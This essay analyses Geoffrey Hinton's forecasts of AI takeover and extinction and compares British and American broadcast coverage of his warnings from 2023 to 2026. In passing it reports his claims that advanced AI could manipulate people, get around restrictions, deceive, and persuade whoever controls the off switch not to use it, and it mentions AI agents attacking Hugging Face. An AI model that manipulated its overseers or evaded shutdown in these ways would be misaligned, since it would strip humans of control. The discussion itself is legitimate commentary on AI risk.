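Hinton's even odds of an attempted AI takeover, given in May 2024, and his 10% to 20% chance of human extinction, given that December, can both be right, because an attempt might fail. Together they imply that between a fifth and two-fifths of attempts would end in extinction. This estimate is rough because the two forecasts cover different periods. The second figure is also uncertain. In Fortune he gives the same 10% to 20% for AI taking over, which people might survive, and calls it a "wild guess".

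By January 2026 Hinton's tone was darker. Tom's Guide's *Why the ‘Godfather of AI’s’ warnings about AI are getting serious attention* quotes him telling *Newsnight*, "It makes me very sad that I put my life into developing this stuff." He also complained that people were not taking the dangers seriously enough. The BBC asked him a question generated by a chatbot, about the most irreversible mistake humanity could make in the next five years. According to an unsigned summary, Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), he answered that it would be to do too little research on how to coexist peacefully with beings more intelligent than their makers.

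He also made a new argument about jobs. Technology companies were investing about a trillion dollars in data centres and chips, and he did not believe subscriptions could ever repay it. He argued that they could recover the money only by selling other companies tools that replace workers. He extended his point about persuasion, saying that a superintelligent system could talk the person in charge of the off switch out of using it.

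Hinton had grown steadily more alarmed, as the public impression suggests, but his timetable had barely moved. The middle of his range from May 2023 falls near the end of 2035, and ten years from January 2026 is early 2036. Stellar Moments reports that he knew of "quite a few reasonable experts" who expected superintelligence within a few years, so part of the field had come to expect it sooner than he did.

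In November 2026 he made a forecast that is much easier to check, warning that AI could cause a large-scale incident that year or the next, such as a temporary blackout of power or financial systems (Booth, 2026, *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton*). Later that month he gave similar warnings to Channel 4 News and described AI systems as "alien beings" (Kennedy, 2026, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*). He had told PBS in 2023 that it was as if aliens had landed and people had failed to take it in "because they speak good English".

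AI reasoning, which Hinton found weak in GPT-4, has improved enormously. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 planned and divided up a long technical job, and that September, according to Ma, Anthropic announced that its Claude model had helped discover an enzyme system with properties similar to the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Puresource News reports that in the early summer of 2026 Hinton expected AI to pass the world's best mathematicians within a decade and thought it might reach Einstein's level within 20 years. AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades, so the first of those forecasts already looks too cautious. For reasoning, his prediction of "soon" has held up well, even before the earliest year in his range. Whether AI is now more intelligent than people overall depends on a definition he never gave the BBC, and in January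 2026 he estimated that superintelligence was still about ten years away.

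## How British and American broadcasters framed the story

In the first week of May 2023, Hinton gave the BBC, CNN and PBS much the same warning. CNN began by asking him how AI could kill people, while the BBC quoted him as saying that he didn't think anyone should stop developing it. The rest of that month's coverage makes it doubtful that British broadcasters told the story more calmly than American ones, as these two reports might suggest.

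Journalists frame a story by choosing what to put first, whom to blame, whom to quote and what remedy to suggest. Horváthová (2025), in *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, a London School of Economics dissertation on British newspapers, explains that journalists suggest a judgement by emphasising some facts and playing down others. Two reporters can therefore quote Hinton accurately and leave their audiences with different opinions.

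### The British reports

The BBC's article begins with the danger and leaves most of the reassurance for later. Besides Hinton, it quotes Matt Clifford, the chairman of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, who spoke in a personal capacity. Clifford saw "an enormous upside" in AI but thought the world had to invest "heavily and urgently" in safety and control. The article also draws on Yoshua Bengio's written explanation of why he signed the pause letter and on Google's statement from Jeff Dean. None of the three disputes Hinton's forecast. The article mentions Yann LeCun, who would have disputed it, only as a co-winner of the Turing Award.

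The BBC's coverage blames almost nobody. Hinton calls Google "very responsible", and the only wrongdoer is a dictator in a hypothetical example. Hinton says that he is an expert on the science, not on policy, and that governments have to make sure AI is developed "with a lot of thought into how to stop it going rogue".

The article's most alarming image comes from the BBC rather than Hinton. The closing explainer starts soberly, with video recommendations, job applications and insurance premiums. It then reports that Google's chief executive did not fully understand everything Bard did, and ends by placing everyone "on a speeding train" that may one day start "building its own tracks". Nothing Hinton says in the article is as fatalistic. The image suggests that governments can do little, although Hinton had just given them a role.

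On the radio, *Newshour* covered the story on the afternoon of 2 May. The programme summary, BBC World Service's *AI 'godfather' warns of danger ahead* (2023), lists it ahead of the court appearance of a Kenyan preacher accused of encouraging his followers to starve themselves. The summary emphasises experts' concern about the speed of AI development. No transcript seems to be public, so it is unclear whether the programme interviewed anyone who disagreed.

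There is less evidence for commercial television. ITN's *Dr Geoffrey Hinton quits Google, warning of dangers of AI technology* (2023) is a catalogue entry for ten seconds of footage from *ITV Evening News*. It describes the reporter Ian Woods "interviewing" ChatGPT, with a synthetic voice reading out its answer. The report therefore quoted the technology itself, although the entry does not record what Woods asked.

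ITV's daytime programme *This Morning* also published a short web item, *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton quits Google and warns of technology dangers*. It consists mostly of a quotation from Hinton's tweet, including his praise of Google, and another from the *New York Times*. It wrongly dates the pause letter to the end of April and describes it as a call to halt AI development. No recording or transcript from that week could be found for Channel 4 News or Sky News.

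### The American reports

CNN's *The Lead with Jake Tapper* (2023) turned to Hinton about 40 minutes into an hour that opened with the American debt limit and the Mexican border. Tapper introduced "a dire warning" and asked, "How could it kill humans?" Hinton said, without describing any killing, that a much smarter AI would be good at manipulating people, because it would have learned that from them, and could program its way around restrictions.

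Tapper then asked whether people should "pull the plug on it right now". Hinton answered that it was not clear the problem could be solved, and that he mainly wanted people to know it was serious. He hoped the United States and China might agree on preventing an AI takeover because, as with nuclear war, both would lose. He also thought technology companies were most likely to work out how to keep AI under control.

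Tapper's hardest question was whether Hinton wished he had done more to support whistleblowers such as Timnit Gebru, who, in Tapper's words, "was forced out of Google" for voicing concerns about AI. Hinton first corrected Tapper, who had called Gebru a man. He then said that it is easier to voice concerns after leaving a company, and that Gebru's concerns "aren't as existentially serious" as the possibility of AI taking over. He never said whether he wished he had supported her. His answer also assumed that a future takeover is the graver problem, which Gebru's side disputes. Tapper then moved on to a clip of Steve Wozniak.

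CNN's written version leaves out this exchange. Korn's headline, *Why the 'Godfather of AI' decided he had to 'blow the whistle'*, comes from another remark, in which Hinton said he wanted "to sort of blow the whistle". The article keeps "sort of", but the headline drops it. The phrase is slightly odd because a whistleblower usually exposes an employer's wrongdoing, and Hinton kept insisting that Google had done nothing wrong.

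Three days later *PBS NewsHour* tied the story to politics. According to the transcript published by Bennett and Cuevas, the segment began with Vice President Kamala Harris telling the heads of AI companies at a White House meeting that they had a "moral obligation" to develop AI safely. Hinton listed false news, polarisation and lost jobs as risks, but said he wanted to talk about AI taking over because many others were discussing the rest. Asked whether the problem was the technology or the people behind it, he said it was the combination, and pointed to defence departments that might want machines to kill people.

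Geoff Bennett also asked Hinton about the critics' argument that talk of a dystopian future "distracts from the very real and immediate risks" such as fraud and discrimination. Hinton called those "very important concerns" and said that people should work on them too. This was more generous than his answer to Tapper about Gebru on the Tuesday, perhaps because Tapper had asked about Hinton's own conduct rather than the problems themselves.

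On 9 May, *Amanpour and Company* had the most dramatic introduction. In PBS's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the "Existential Threat" of AI* (2023), Christiane Amanpour told viewers that Hinton believed the threat of AI "might be even more urgent than climate change". He does not make that comparison in the interview itself, and mentions climate change only as something AI could help people understand. She may have taken the comparison from another interview.

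Hinton's conversation with Hari Sreenivasan is long and quite measured. He proposed treating fake videos like counterfeit money, with ten years in prison for anyone who makes a video with AI and does not label it. He complained that everybody wanted to "spin the story" as him leaving over Google's bad behaviour, which he called "more or less the opposite of the truth". But he also said, without being asked about extinction, that humanity might be "just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence".

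CBS, which had interviewed Hinton in March, framed the story most plainly of the American broadcasters. The headline of CBS News' *"Godfather of artificial intelligence" leaves Google* gives his reason for leaving as wanting to talk about the technology's "potential dangers". In a reposted copy, the opening paragraphs quote the part of his tweet that explains his departure and praises Google, but omit his complaint about the *New York Times*.

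NPR, the American public radio network, broadcast Allyn's report, *"The godfather of AI" warns of AI possibly outperforming humans*, on 27 May. It opened with the rapper Snoop Dogg, who had heard about Hinton's warnings and wondered aloud whether he was in a movie. Allyn said some of the warnings sounded "a little bit like doomsday for mankind" and played Hinton's remark that machines might "get bad motives and take control". He then said Hinton meant something more like disinformation campaigns that could interfere with elections. Allyn was probably trying to make the threat sound less like science fiction, but he replaced it with a smaller danger that Hinton had distinguished from it in nearly every other interview.

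The table compares the reports for which enough of the text survives.

| Report | First danger | Responsibility | Other voices | Remedy | Critics of Hinton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC article | Chatbots more intelligent than people | Possible "bad actors"; governments must oversee AI | Clifford, Bengio, Dean | Investment in safety; government care | None |
| CNN | AI that manipulates or kills people | Nobody in particular | Wozniak | More research; a US–China agreement | None, but Tapper raises Gebru |
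| *PBS NewsHour* (Bennett and Cuevas) | False news, then takeover | The technology together with its makers | Harris, quoted briefly | Equal resources for building AI and controlling it | Bennett puts their case |
| *Amanpour and Company* (PBS) | Takeover | Society, for unequal gains; some politicians, for fakes | None | Half the money for control; prison for unlabelled fakes | None |
| NPR (Allyn) | Takeover | Politicians must act | Snoop Dogg | Equal time and money for guardrails | None |

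### Whether AI development should stop

Hinton's answers on whether to stop developing AI look inconsistent. He told the BBC "I don't think we should stop", CNN "I don't think we can stop the progress", and PBS that it would be "a big mistake to stop developing this stuff". Yet he had told the *New York Times* that companies should not scale AI up further until they understood whether they could control it.

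Hinton's first three answers are compatible. He told the BBC and PBS that he thought stopping AI development would not be good, because of its benefits to medicine and much else, and he told CNN that he did not think stopping was possible.

The *Times* remark is harder to reconcile with the BBC's coverage. Research Live's *Geoffrey Hinton quits Google and warns of dangers of AI*, a news item for market researchers, read it as a call to pause development, so its readers learned roughly the opposite of what the BBC's did. Perhaps Hinton was distinguishing between developing AI and making the networks larger, since a company could stop training bigger networks and still teach existing ones to read medical scans.

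Hinton told Sreenivasan that he refused to sign the pause letter because a pause "just wasn't feasible". He called the letter "completely unrealistic", though perhaps useful for getting attention.

Hinton wanted money for AI to be split more evenly between development and work on its dangers. He estimated that about 99% went to development and 1% to the dangers. He told both PBS programmes that the two should get equal resources, and NPR reported a similar idea. The proposal is missing from the BBC's article and from the CNN interview, where he said he had no solution, so the earliest audiences heard his warning without it.

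### Was the British coverage calmer?

The BBC's article gives the benefits of AI more room than Tapper's interview, in which Hinton mentions none. But the two PBS interviews contain even more about the benefits, including better solar panels, flood prediction and a family doctor who has seen hundreds of millions of patients. CBS used a milder headline than some British outlets. The Independent, a British newspaper, used material from the BBC interview in a 48-second clip titled *AI 'godfather' warns of 'existential risk' of robotic intelligence after quitting Google*. In the part it quotes, Hinton compares biological systems with digital ones and doesn't mention robots.

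The alarm in the British and American reports also came from different sources. At the BBC, it came from Hinton's example of Putin and the writer's image of a speeding train. On CNN and *Amanpour and Company*, it came largely from the presenters' questions and introductions, which were more sensational than Hinton's answers.

Much of this comes from the difference between an edited article and a television interview. The BBC's journalists could add comments from Clifford and a statement from Google after speaking to Hinton, and they rearranged his sentences several times. Tapper had a few minutes and could not redo the interview, so his mistake about Gebru went on air as he made it. The interviewers' questions mattered at least as much. Hinton talked about Putin when the BBC asked him to explain "bad actors", and about manipulation when Tapper asked about killing. Only Bennett asked about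 distraction from present harms, so only PBS viewers heard Hinton accept that those harms deserved as much attention as his own concern, or at least serious work.

British broadcasters also have a legal duty of due impartiality in news, which requires balance appropriate to the subject but not necessarily equal time for every side. The BBC applies the same standard to its website. American broadcasters have had no comparable rule since 1987, when the federal regulator dropped its fairness doctrine. The BBC's article includes nobody who thought Hinton was wrong, which suggests that the British duty did not shape this story. An American programme came closest to including such a critic. However, a broadcaster can achieve balance across several programmes, so a critic may have appeared elsewhere on the BBC that day.

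British and American coverage overlapped. The American business programme Marketplace carried a BBC World Service report, *The 'Godfather' of AI warns of the technology's danger* (2023), which told American listeners of Hinton's "stark warning to the BBC". The episode also covered HSBC's profits and preparations for the coronation of King Charles.

### Research on coverage of AI

No published content analysis seems to compare how British and American broadcasters covered Hinton's resignation. Researchers have mostly studied newspapers and websites over longer periods, and their results give little support to the idea that British coverage is calmer.

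Horváthová cites Roe and Perkins's analysis of British headlines about AI from the first five months of 2023, a period that includes Hinton's departure. The most common theme was "impending danger", with 248 headlines, or 37% of the total. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a Swedish study, cites research that found American articles on generative AI more positive overall than other English-language ones, mostly because of specialised and local outlets. Neither result is about television, but both give some reason to doubt the stereotype that American coverage is more alarmist than British coverage.

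*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analysed 31,252 online articles from six countries, including Britain and the United States, published between January 2022 and October 2024. The researchers used a language model to identify the harms in the articles and sort them into seven kinds of risk. Economic and environmental harms appeared in similar shares of British (36.8%) and American (37.3%) articles. Malicious use, such as disinformation and cyberattacks, appeared in 38.0% of British articles and 31.1% of American ones, the lowest share of the six countries. The United States had one of the two highest shares for failures and dangers of AI systems themselves.

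The BBC's interest in bad actors and CNN's in what AI might do by itself match this pattern, but a single pair of interviews could match it by chance. The researchers could also retrieve only 17.5% of the articles they had found, partly because of paywalls, so their sample leans towards free news sites.

Other studies disagree about how alarming AI coverage was. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that coverage became more cautious and "even alarmist" after ChatGPT's release. *Disappointment or hype?*, an analysis of three leading American dailies, also found a cautious tone, but with more attention to everyday uses and current effects than to speculative futures. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a review of 30 studies, most of which found that coverage was largely positive and focused on economics. Hinton's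 resignation was probably an unusual story, since a speculative future was the main reason to report it.

The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes research on the *New York Times* and leading Dutch and Brazilian newspapers up to September 2023, which found a recurring discourse of "open-ended technological inevitability". This closely matches Hinton's interviews, in which he told CNN that progress could not be stopped and PBS that he did not know whether there was any turning back. Reporters who wrote this way may partly have been repeating experts like him.

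### Two recent interviews

Tapper interviewed Hinton again on CNN's *State of the Union* on 28 December 2025. The trailer used Hinton's line that without a solution "we will be toast", but the interview was broader than the one in 2023. Hinton said he was "probably more worried" than before because AI had become better at reasoning and deceiving people. This time Tapper asked about the benefits and whether the risks outweighed them. Hinton said he didn't know. When Tapper suggested that his 10% to 20% chance of an AI takeover might strike viewers as alarmist, Hinton called it "a very real fear".

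Hinton was much more specific about blame than in 2023. He said that OpenAI had moved from safety towards profit, that Meta had always cared more about profit, and that Anthropic was probably the most concerned with safety. He wanted the law to require companies to test chatbots for harms such as encouraging children to kill themselves, and called President Trump's attempt to prevent regulation "crazy". Senator Bernie Sanders then suggested a moratorium on new data centres, and Senator Katie Britt promoted a bill that would make companies criminally liable if their chatbots encouraged young people towards suicide.

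Siobhan Kennedy interviewed Hinton for the British programme Channel 4 News in November 2026, and her written account is more frightening. She asked whether AI might really exterminate mankind, and he saw "a significant chance of that". Kennedy herself adds that after superintelligence "all bets are off, folks". Her headline is milder than the interview. Its "Chernobyl" refers to a large accident. Landymore (2026) reported in *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"* that Hinton considered such an accident only a matter of time, but a blackout is a far smaller disaster than extinction.

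Kennedy places Hinton firmly among those who want to slow AI down. Hinton also doubted Anthropic's argument that it should keep developing AI in case China got there first, although in 2023 he had cited China to explain why a pause would fail. These positions are compatible, since a rival's refusal to stop does not make racing wise, but Hinton's emphasis had changed.

Neither Kennedy nor Tapper included an expert who rejected Hinton's forecast. Tapper, the American, gave more attention to legislation and AI's current harms, while Kennedy, the British broadcaster, was more apocalyptic. CNN and the BBC had given the opposite impression in May 2023. The comparison is uneven because Kennedy was writing a personal long read about Anthropic's stock market flotation, while Tapper had an hour of television for AI.
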